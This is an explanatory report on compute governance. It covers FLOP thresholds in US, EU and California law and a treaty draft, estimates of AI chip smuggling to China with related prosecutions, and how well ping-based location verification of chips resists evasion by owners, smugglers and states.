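# Limiting AI Through Chips, Cloud Access and Sensors: How Well It Works Against Evasion

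## How computing limits are meant to work, and who might evade them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Developers train a modern AI model by running large amounts of text or other data through specialised chips, which adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over weeks or months until its output is good enough to use. A few governments now base legal duties on how much computing a training run uses. Researchers have proposed much stricter limits, including an international ban on the largest training runs and chips that stop working when a licence expires. Developers may be able to evade any of these measures by hiding the hardware, splitting up the work or tampering with the chips.

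### Why hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out what became the usual argument for limiting AI through computing power. An AI system needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a copy of the data, the algorithms or a finished model can make another, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to supply. A developer at the frontier often needs thousands of them in one large data centre, which uses so much electricity that outsiders can notice. Regulators can also measure computing power, so a law can refer to a specific amount.

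The supply chain also helps because it depends on a few companies, as Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. It is therefore feasible to count chips as they leave the factory, but harder to know who holds them afterwards. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which found 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

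Regulators care about what a model can do, and computing power is only a stand-in for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before it is trained. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models could be dangerous even with little computing power, and that hardware controls will miss them. They still advise against regulating small-scale computing because doing so would intrude on ordinary users.

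### Measuring a training run

The basic unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer (the letters stand for floating-point operation). The total number of FLOP that go into training measures the size of the run. A rule of thumb gives that total from two facts about the model:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The six is there because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more when the training software works out how to correct the model.

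Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, so training it takes about 6 × 405 billion, or 2.4 trillion, floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives Meta's reported total as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing that total by the operations per token gives a training set of roughly 15.6 trillion tokens. A regulator who knows any two of parameter count, token count and total compute can check the third, although the parameter and token counts normally come from the developer.

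FLOP measure a total number of operations, like kilometres driven, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Because chips differ in speed, policy proposals convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. This is the speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Summary* of a treaty draft with the same thresholds puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

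Dividing the total operations in a run by the chips' speed gives the time the run takes. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second at peak speed, so they need a little over seven days for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. Real runs fall short of peak speed; at half of it, both times double. Scher and colleagues rely on this arithmetic. If nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored buildings, a forbidden run on unmonitored chips becomes too slow to be worth attempting, provided that nobody combines separate groups of chips for one run.

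That proviso makes the definition of a cluster important. Sastry and colleagues use the word for any amount of computing power that works as a single system, even when its parts are far apart. US Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), counted only machines in a single data centre, joined by links faster than 100 gigabits per second and capable of 10^20 operations per second. That capacity is equal to about 101,000 H100s, the unit the treaty draft uses. The treaty draft's threshold is about 6,000 times lower, and it also counts chips in different places if their owner networks them to work together. It adds a limit on total memory to make training across many small sites harder.

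### How a chip can identify itself

Several proposals require a chip to report on itself to someone who does not trust its owner. This feature could be built into firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip's own functions, because the maker can change firmware after sale. A device key is a secret number stored in the chip that lets it prove its identity to an outside party. Attestation is a signed statement by the chip about its identity, software or state.

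The maker stores a secret key in the chip and publishes the matching public key. To check the chip, the verifier sends it a new random number. The chip combines this number with a description of its firmware, signs the result with the secret key, and sends it back. The verifier then checks the signature against the public key. An old answer fails this check because it contains a different random number.

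A valid signature shows that the responder holds the chip's secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can use another machine to impersonate the chip. Attestation also covers only what the chip measures. A correct report about firmware, for example, does not show which building the chip is in. Scher and colleagues call remote attestation an early-stage technology and expect that owners could evade it wherever inspectors do not know where the chips are. An owner could, for example, decline the firmware update that contains it.

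### The limits in law and the limits on paper

| Instrument | Status | Training threshold | Hardware threshold | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^20 FLOP per second in one data centre | Reporting |
| EU AI Act | In force; enforcement of these rules since August 2026 | 10^25 FLOP | None | Safety duties and reporting |
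| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | None | Published disclosures, incident reporting |
| Treaty draft by Scher and colleagues | Proposal, 2025 | 10^22 FLOP; 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | Approval and monitoring above the lower figure, prohibition above the higher; registration of hardware |

Only the treaty draft forbids training runs for being too large. Under the other three, a developer may train as large a model as it can pay for if it completes the required paperwork and safety work.

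The executive order required companies to tell the US government what training they were doing or planning, who held the finished model and how they protected it, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Anyone who acquired a cluster above the hardware threshold had to report its location and total computing power. These requirements ended when the order was revoked in January 2025.

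Under EU law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page (consolidated text of July 2026). Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and it can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve. The rules began to apply in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Since then, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

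California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to a law firm's notice, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The statute's text, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts computing for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10^26-operation threshold. Every developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. From 2027 a state agency must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who they cover.

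Which models are covered depends on the threshold. Rahman lists DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European line but would have been prohibited under the treaty. GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25, is above the European line and below California's. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models, as of mid-2025, that already exceed their ban. Because many of these are freely downloadable, they add a separate prohibition on retraining existing models with more than 10^23 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

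Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom (which relies on voluntary testing) have all depended on developers' self-reported figures, and that none has set up an independent technical way to check them.

### Where a control can act

The chip itself, the company that rents it out, or a sensor monitoring the building could check compliance with a computing limit. Ansari catalogues 20 hardware-level mechanisms and sorts them by purpose. Monitoring shows what the hardware is doing, verification tests whether a developer's claim about it is true, and enforcement stops or penalises a violation.

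A chip could in principle do all these jobs. Counters can tally operations, attestation can support a claim about software, and an expired licence can halt the chip. The H100 already has counters for operations and memory traffic, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and anyone with access to the firmware interface can reach them. Ansari judges that counters an owner could not falsify still need research, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips carried them.

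Cloud providers are much further along because they already record which chips a customer used, for how long and in what network arrangement, in order to bill them. They can also ask for proof of identity and close accounts. But they can only monitor their own data centres, so they have no record of what a company does on chips it owns.

Sensors include electricity meters, instruments inside a data centre and satellites that detect waste heat. They can work without any change to the chip, which makes them attractive for hardware already sold, but they measure only the side effects of computing. A meter can show that a building draws 20 megawatts, but someone has to infer whether the load is AI training or a climate simulation. Sensors also cannot stop the computing themselves, so someone has to act on the alarm.

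Two numbers describe how good such an inference is. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a sensor or test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a test that flags every building has a perfect detection rate. The value of an alarm also depends on how rare violations are. Ansari found no published study that measures false alarms in detecting training from power use.

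### Who might evade

Ansari divides potential evaders into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states. An evader's overall resources matter, but knowing what it already has is more useful for judging a particular control.

A smuggler controls the name on a chip's order, its shipping papers and its resale, so export rules are the obvious limit for a smuggler to evade. The smuggler usually has no reason to open the chip and passes it on intact, which leaves the buyer to deal with any feature that acts after delivery.

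A cloud customer trying to evade limits never touches the hardware, but does control the identity behind the account, the software that runs, and how a job is divided among providers. Ansari notes that a customer turned away by one company can spread the work over several others, so that no single provider sees all of it. On-chip controls are strongest against this kind of evader, as long as the provider is honest, because the provider has physical custody of the chips.

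The chip's owner keeps it in their own building, controls its power and network connection, and has as much time as they like to tamper with it. They can refuse updates or open the casing. Any mechanism inside the chip has to keep working while the person it restricts has physical possession of it, which is a much harder engineering problem than keeping out a remote attacker.

An operator of many small sites also owns the chips, and chooses how large each site is and where to put it. The operator keeps each site below the size at which registration is required and links the sites over the internet for a single training run, without tampering with the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as violations require less computing, finding hidden hardware is the first part of enforcement to fail.

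A state can do everything other evaders can, and it also controls customs, electricity records and the terms on which foreign inspectors enter the country. It may have its own chip factories too. Ansari does not think hardware can be made tamper-proof against a state and proposes a lower standard, tamper evidence, which means that interference should leave traces an inspector will find. The proposal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections. Tamper-evident hardware is easier to build, but it works only if inspectors can get to the chips and other governments are willing to act on their reports.

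## Export controls and smuggled chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These export controls are the largest real test of a computing limit so far, because they cover chips worth billions of dollars and many buyers want to get round them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces the rules. The department tightened them in October 2023, and in April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The government then lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025 and has allowed sales of the H200 since December 2025.

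An export control restricts who may buy a chip but doesn't change the chip itself, so it works only if someone on the selling side knows where the chip will end up.

### The sales chain

US companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but they often do not sell them directly to the people who use them. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching its user, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Each seller mainly knows its own customer, so a designer that carefully vetted the server manufacturer may still not know who ends up with the chip. Factories outside the United States make the chips, so many never pass through US customs.

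Export controls can be evaded at every step of the supply chain. A server maker can sell to a front company that claims to be the end user. A reseller may be a shell company. Even a genuine data centre operator can order more servers than it installs. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips that probably reached China, some through university purchases and others through transshipment in Southeast Asia.

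Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in the region. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire points to several warning signs in its record. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after its ownership passed to a newly formed Singapore entity. It had no customers then, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without needing a licence, because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers reportedly kept supplying it.

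### How many chips

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. Three groups have tried to estimate it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were diverted in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI then built its own model and compared all three estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

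| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The most often repeated figure, over 450,000 chips smuggled in two years, appears in Tavenner's interview and is close to Epoch AI's count of chips. ChinaTalk's similar figure of 452,000 measures computing speed, not the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates a higher total computing speed than ChinaTalk does, mainly because Epoch AI's researchers think more of the recently smuggled chips are Nvidia's newer, faster B200 and B300.

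Epoch AI's researchers worked from two directions. For the first estimate they added up the publicly alleged cases of missing or diverted chips in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Some allegations are false and some shipments never arrived, so they reduced that total. They then raised it to allow for smuggling that no journalist or prosecutor has noticed. In simplified form:

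S = A × r / d

The total smuggled (S) is the amount alleged (A) times the share of it that reached China (r), divided by the share of real smuggling that has come to light (d). If r is one half, 141,000 H100-equivalents arrived in the known cases. The total is then 282,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden, and 1.41 million, five times as much on the same evidence, if 90% is hidden. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to the hidden share as that share grows. Going from 50% to 60% hidden adds a quarter to the total, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it.

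Nobody has measured the detection rate, d, for smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median of 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI chose financial crimes over drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct the earlier deals. The analogy is sensible, but it isn't direct evidence about chips, and the range around the median is wide, given as 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents smuggled.

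The alleged total depends heavily on a few cases, and Megaspeed alone contributes 111,000 of the 282,000. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that an Nvidia audit in late 2025 could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If they are right, the alleged total falls to 171,000. But Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China. That network alone would account for half of Epoch AI's estimate, although it is unclear how much those shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

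The second estimate is based on sales inside China, where selling the chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one handles (roughly 200 to 12,000 a year), then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Averaging the two estimates gives the headline figure of 660,000 and narrows the range, perhaps too much, since some of the same chips probably appear in both estimates.

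Customs data offer a check that does not depend on d. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap does not prove smuggling, and it covers only one route. That amount would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the price per unit of computing in the largest prosecution.

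### Three prosecutions

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The network centred on Hao Global, a Texas company that a US attorney described as a shell with virtually no assets. Its owner bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and exported them under false descriptions, according to Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026). Epoch AI, citing a plea deal, counts 1,776 chips that reached China.

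A Florida case was far smaller. Prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a Tampa company, exported 400 older A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand and received $3.89 million from China. Those chips amount to only 126 H100-equivalents. Agents stopped a second shipment, of 50 H200s.

The Super Micro case is much larger than either. On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege that he and two colleagues arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed them on to China. They put a firm value only on the servers that arrived in April and May 2025, which Epoch AI and Dennis give as $510 million and the think tank FDD (2026) gives as $150 million. The indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, also alleges that most of the servers went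 to China because the buyer had no capacity to use them. Press reports identify the buyer as a Bangkok firm. Grunewald notes that its purchases would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while Thailand has a few hundred megawatts in total.

That mismatch was visible from the size of the orders, without inspecting any shipments. BIS put a hold on shipments to the buyer, but the indictment came long afterwards. Including a fourth case, against a California reseller, Dennis counts eleven people charged since November 2025 over about $974 million in chips and servers. At Super Micro's prices, that is roughly 55,000 H100-equivalents, a twelfth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Several of these charges have not yet been tested in court.

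### Who checks

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and end-use checks, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are there, but it has few people to do this work. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the bureau as under-resourced and without the tools or reach to follow chips across global supply chains, and recommends more investigators, including attachés posted to transshipment hubs. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also calls the bureau's resources "extremely constrained". According to Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress,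 would require chips to support location verification.

Smugglers can also deceive end-use inspectors. In written testimony to a House committee, Allen cited a report that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming passed off other servers as the ones they had already sent to China. Authorities have also tried to catch shipments in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US agents hid tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. Malaysia seized $12.2 million worth of falsely declared servers in October 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). That is well under 1% of the Malaysian trade gap.

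Since 16 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS can now question a buyer before the chips leave, but it is still a small bureau and has to review the applications.

Much of the checking has therefore fallen to Nvidia, which earns money from each sale. On 17 May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of diversion to China, that the hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). On 3 December 2026 he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, opened by listing smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as ways around the controls, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before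 the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Huang told Scott he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, his first public admission of the trade, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang denied that his earlier assurances were lies. According to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026), he said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips, and that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was doing so. His 2025 "no evidence" remark is hard to defend as a description of the evidence, because he testified that he had learned of the US investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company within about six weeks of the remark. He blamed "sources of leakages" along the supply chain, according to Gulf News' *Nvidia's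 Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. His admission confirms that smuggling happens, but he gave the senators no number that would change the existing estimates.

### Whether leaky controls still work

Four days after he denied that any chips had been diverted, Huang called the export controls "a failure" (Dyos, 2025). Nvidia had just written off $5.5 billion of inventory because of the H20 restriction, and its share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% in about four years, so his complaint was evidently not about smuggling. Critics now argue instead that smuggling on this scale shows the controls cannot work.

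Smuggled chips would provide about a third of China's AI computing power under Epoch AI's median estimate, and the majority at the top of its range. They would be only about 3% of the world's supply, roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the end of 2025. BISI cites an estimate that the United States would have 21 to 49 times China's AI computing capacity if it exported no chips there. Smuggling a few hundred thousand chips narrows that lead but cannot close it.

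Prices suggest that the controls still limit China's supply of chips. Smuggled servers sell for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese developer with a fixed budget gets between half and two-thirds as much hardware as it would at that price. If chips were easy to smuggle, competition between dealers would have pushed the premium down. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, likewise treat legal H200 sales as a way for Chinese firms to make up for a shortage of computing power, which those firms would not have if smuggling met their needs. CSIS concludes that controls can delay China's progress without decisively blocking it, and points to DeepSeek, which built competitive models partly with smuggled hardware.

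Tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because of the H20 restriction, and the Financial Times found that more than $1 billion in chips was smuggled during the roughly three months the restriction lasted. Legal sales are unlikely to end the trade. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences, fewer than the number of chips Nvidia's first audit of Megaspeed could not find. He also calculates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, so even if customs stopped all smuggling, China would still have the computing power it rents abroad.

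How much leakage a limit can tolerate depends on its purpose. The export controls are meant to keep China behind the United States, and they can do that even if 3% of the world's chips are smuggled past them. A ban on large training runs can tolerate far less. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a smuggler who reportedly handled one order of 2,400 H100s for $120 million. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training at 10^24 FLOP, which those chips would reach in about ten days at half their peak speed.

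## Checking where a chip is by timing its signals

BIS has to look for smuggled chips through paperwork, tips and visits, because nothing about a chip changes when it crosses a border. Location verification would get evidence of a chip's location from the chip itself. Most researchers who have compared the options favour ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply cannot have come from far away.

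### The exchange and the distance limit

The method times the signed exchange that attestation uses. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a new random number and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Only the chip holds its device key, so another machine closer to the landmark cannot reply in its place.

Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the cable between landmark and chip is L km long, and that signing, routing and waiting take q milliseconds in total. The round trip, T, is then

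T = 2L / 200 + q

which gives L = 100(T − q). The landmark cannot measure q, but q is never negative, and a cable is never shorter than the straight-line distance d between its ends. Therefore

d ≤ 100T

Each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from the chip after 2 milliseconds, and one in Kuala Lumpur after 4. The chip must therefore be within 200 km of Singapore and 400 km of Kuala Lumpur. If the company had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the first reply would have taken at least 26 milliseconds. The Singapore reading alone rules out China. But the two readings don't prove that the chip is in Johor, because the area within both distances also contains Singapore and several Indonesian islands.

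The figure of 200 km applies only to ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who wanted a limit no network could beat would allow 150 km of distance for each millisecond of round-trip time. At that speed, a reply from Shenzhen would still take 17 milliseconds.

### Network delay and nearby borders

Real replies are slower than the formula's ideal because cables follow roads and coastlines, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, never nearer. Ordinary network delays therefore cannot hide a smuggled chip, but they can make a lawful chip fail the test. A landmark can remove most of the queueing delay by sending many pings and keeping the fastest reply, but this cannot remove the delay caused by an indirect cable route.

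How often lawful chips fail depends mostly on how far the landmark is from the nearest forbidden territory. Singapore is about 2,000 km from Hainan, the closest Chinese province, so a landmark there can clear any chip that replies within 20 milliseconds. Bangkok is roughly 800 km from the Chinese border, so the limit there is 8 milliseconds. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the border, so its limit is 1.4 milliseconds. A chip 150 km south of a Hanoi landmark would fail even on a perfect line, and only a closer landmark could clear it. The method therefore works much better in Malaysia and Singapore, where much of the alleged smuggling has taken place, than in northern Vietnam.

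*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that delay-based methods are precise to between about 10 km and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the network. CSET's more recent figure is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but too coarse to tell Johor Bahru from Singapore, across the strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

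A regulator could reduce false alarms by assuming a more realistic network speed. If typical traffic moves at half the ideal speed, each millisecond of round trip corresponds to 50 km, so a 10-millisecond reply suggests a chip 500 km away, although the physical limit is 1,000 km. IAPS warns that an owner with dark fibre, meaning private cable free of public traffic, could get consistently faster replies than this estimate assumes, which would make the chip seem nearer than it is. The regulator would therefore lose the guarantee that made timing attractive, which is that the chip can be no farther away than the calculated distance.

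IAPS therefore separates two checks: showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, and working out where an unknown chip is. The first requires only an upper limit on distance, and an owner who deliberately slows the replies just makes the chip look more suspicious. The second requires the regulator to turn delays into a position, so an owner can mislead the regulator by adding delay. IAPS thinks the first check, meant to counter smuggling, is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, and it lists unresolved problems with the second.

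### Other ways to find a chip

GPS is far more precise, but the device calculates and reports its own position, so the verifier has to trust the report. IAPS found that faking a GPS signal can cost as little as $200, compared with $50,000 for each H100 in the smuggling order described earlier. Satellite signals are also weak inside data centres.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Main weakness |
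|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | The device calculates its position from satellite signals | About 3 to 100 m | Cheap to fake; poor reception indoors |
| Network topology | The verifier compares nearby transmitters or internet addresses with a map | About 50 to 500 m | Relies on insecure public systems; usually needs an added antenna |
| Ping-based | Landmarks time signed replies | About 10 to 1,000 km | Coarse; needs many secure landmarks |
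| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the site | The exact building | Labour; decoy hardware; advance warning |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends hardware to an inspector | None for the chip's usual site | The owner controls what arrives |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | Depends on proof of where the camera is | The owner controls the picture |

An owner who can mail a chip to an inspector from Malaysia can also mail it from China, so mail-in inspection is better evidence of who has the chip than of where it normally runs. A physical visit avoids that problem, but decoys, which BISI describes as non-functional replica servers, can still fool the inspector. A replica has no genuine device key, so an inspector could expose one by asking each server for a signed reply.

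*Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, from Semiconductor Engineering, describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm each other's presence. A smuggler would break this pattern by removing one machine but not by moving the whole group together, and the group's messages do not show which country it is in.

### What CSET's comparison found

CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen made the most detailed comparison of these methods in their September 2026 report, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and three kinds of geolocation, and that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also failed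 on verifiability or accuracy.

To choose between the two methods that passed, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

Part of the reason is that inspections cost more as they cover more sites. A programme that visits a tenth of all sites will find about a tenth of the missing chips, if they are spread evenly and inspectors always notice them, and it must pay for twice as many visits to find twice as many. Landmarks can ping every connected chip, so adding another thousand chips costs little once the servers are running. CSET therefore expects the advantage of ping-based checks to grow as companies deploy more chips.

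The ten million simulations show that the ranking holds across the assumptions the researchers tried, which is useful when nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert. Because they are not observations of real smuggling, they cannot show how many smugglers a real system would catch. Feldgoise said location checks would deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but called the exact amount "unknowable".

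IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 20 H100s in the smuggling order. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS figure looks optimistic for a worldwide system that has to keep its landmarks secure and follow up every alarm. But even ten times that amount would be small compared with the trade the system is meant to police.

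CSET is also much less enthusiastic about location checks than its cost ranking might suggest. Its report concludes that they would help enforcement by producing leads, but that their shortcomings limit their net value and have received too little attention. It recommends letting companies try different methods first, after which BIS could mandate the one it judged most suitable. CSET's companion cost analysis favours a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Inspectors can use suspicious landmark readings to decide where to go.

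### Where the method fails

If someone extracts a chip's device key, another machine near the landmark can use it to reply while the real chip runs elsewhere, and the timing will look correct. The method therefore depends on physically protecting the keys, which matters even more for chips that need a licence to run.

Each chip has its own key, so stealing one does not defeat the location checks for a whole data centre. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software or firmware checks are easier to fake than checks in tamper-proof hardware would be. It defends them as a cheap deterrent because a large smuggling project would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This argument is good for ordinary resellers but weaker for a state, which can afford a specialised laboratory and may find a fault that exposes many keys at once. IAPS also says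 that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate delay-based systems.

Most evaders would find it easier to disconnect the chip. A silent chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or inside an air-gapped data centre (one with no outside network connection). If 1% of 100,000 honest chips were silent in a given week, BIS would have 1,000 unexplained absences to sort through. Grouping them by owner and site would help, since a thousand silent chips at one address would suggest a different cause from a thousand scattered around the world.

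Chips in crates also cannot respond to a ping, because they need power and a network connection to do so. In the Megaspeed case, where Nvidia visited warehouses to look for the missing chips, pings could not have shown whether the chips were there unless someone had unpacked them and plugged them in.

Existing hardware is another gap. IAPS thinks the method probably needs no new components, and the Foundation for American Innovation proposes running it inside confidential computing environments, protected areas on some existing chips that keep data and keys away from the rest of the machine. Chips without such an area would be easier to impersonate. Those with one may still need new firmware, which a company that has already smuggled its chips into China has no reason to install.

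### A registry of chips

To investigate a chip that does not reply, a regulator must first know that the chip exists, which it could learn from a chip registry. As IAPS describes it, the registry would hold each chip's unique identifier, its buyer and the place or country where it should be. A timed reply can show that a particular chip is outside China even without a registry, but a registry would also let BIS check the reply against the declared site and notice when a chip that should reply does not.

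Mobile phone networks already do something similar. Each phone has a unique number, and the network can refuse to connect one whose number is on a list of stolen phones. This works because a stolen phone is of little use as a phone without the network that checks the list. A chip registry would lack this means of enforcement, since a smuggled chip can train a model without contacting anyone outside the building.

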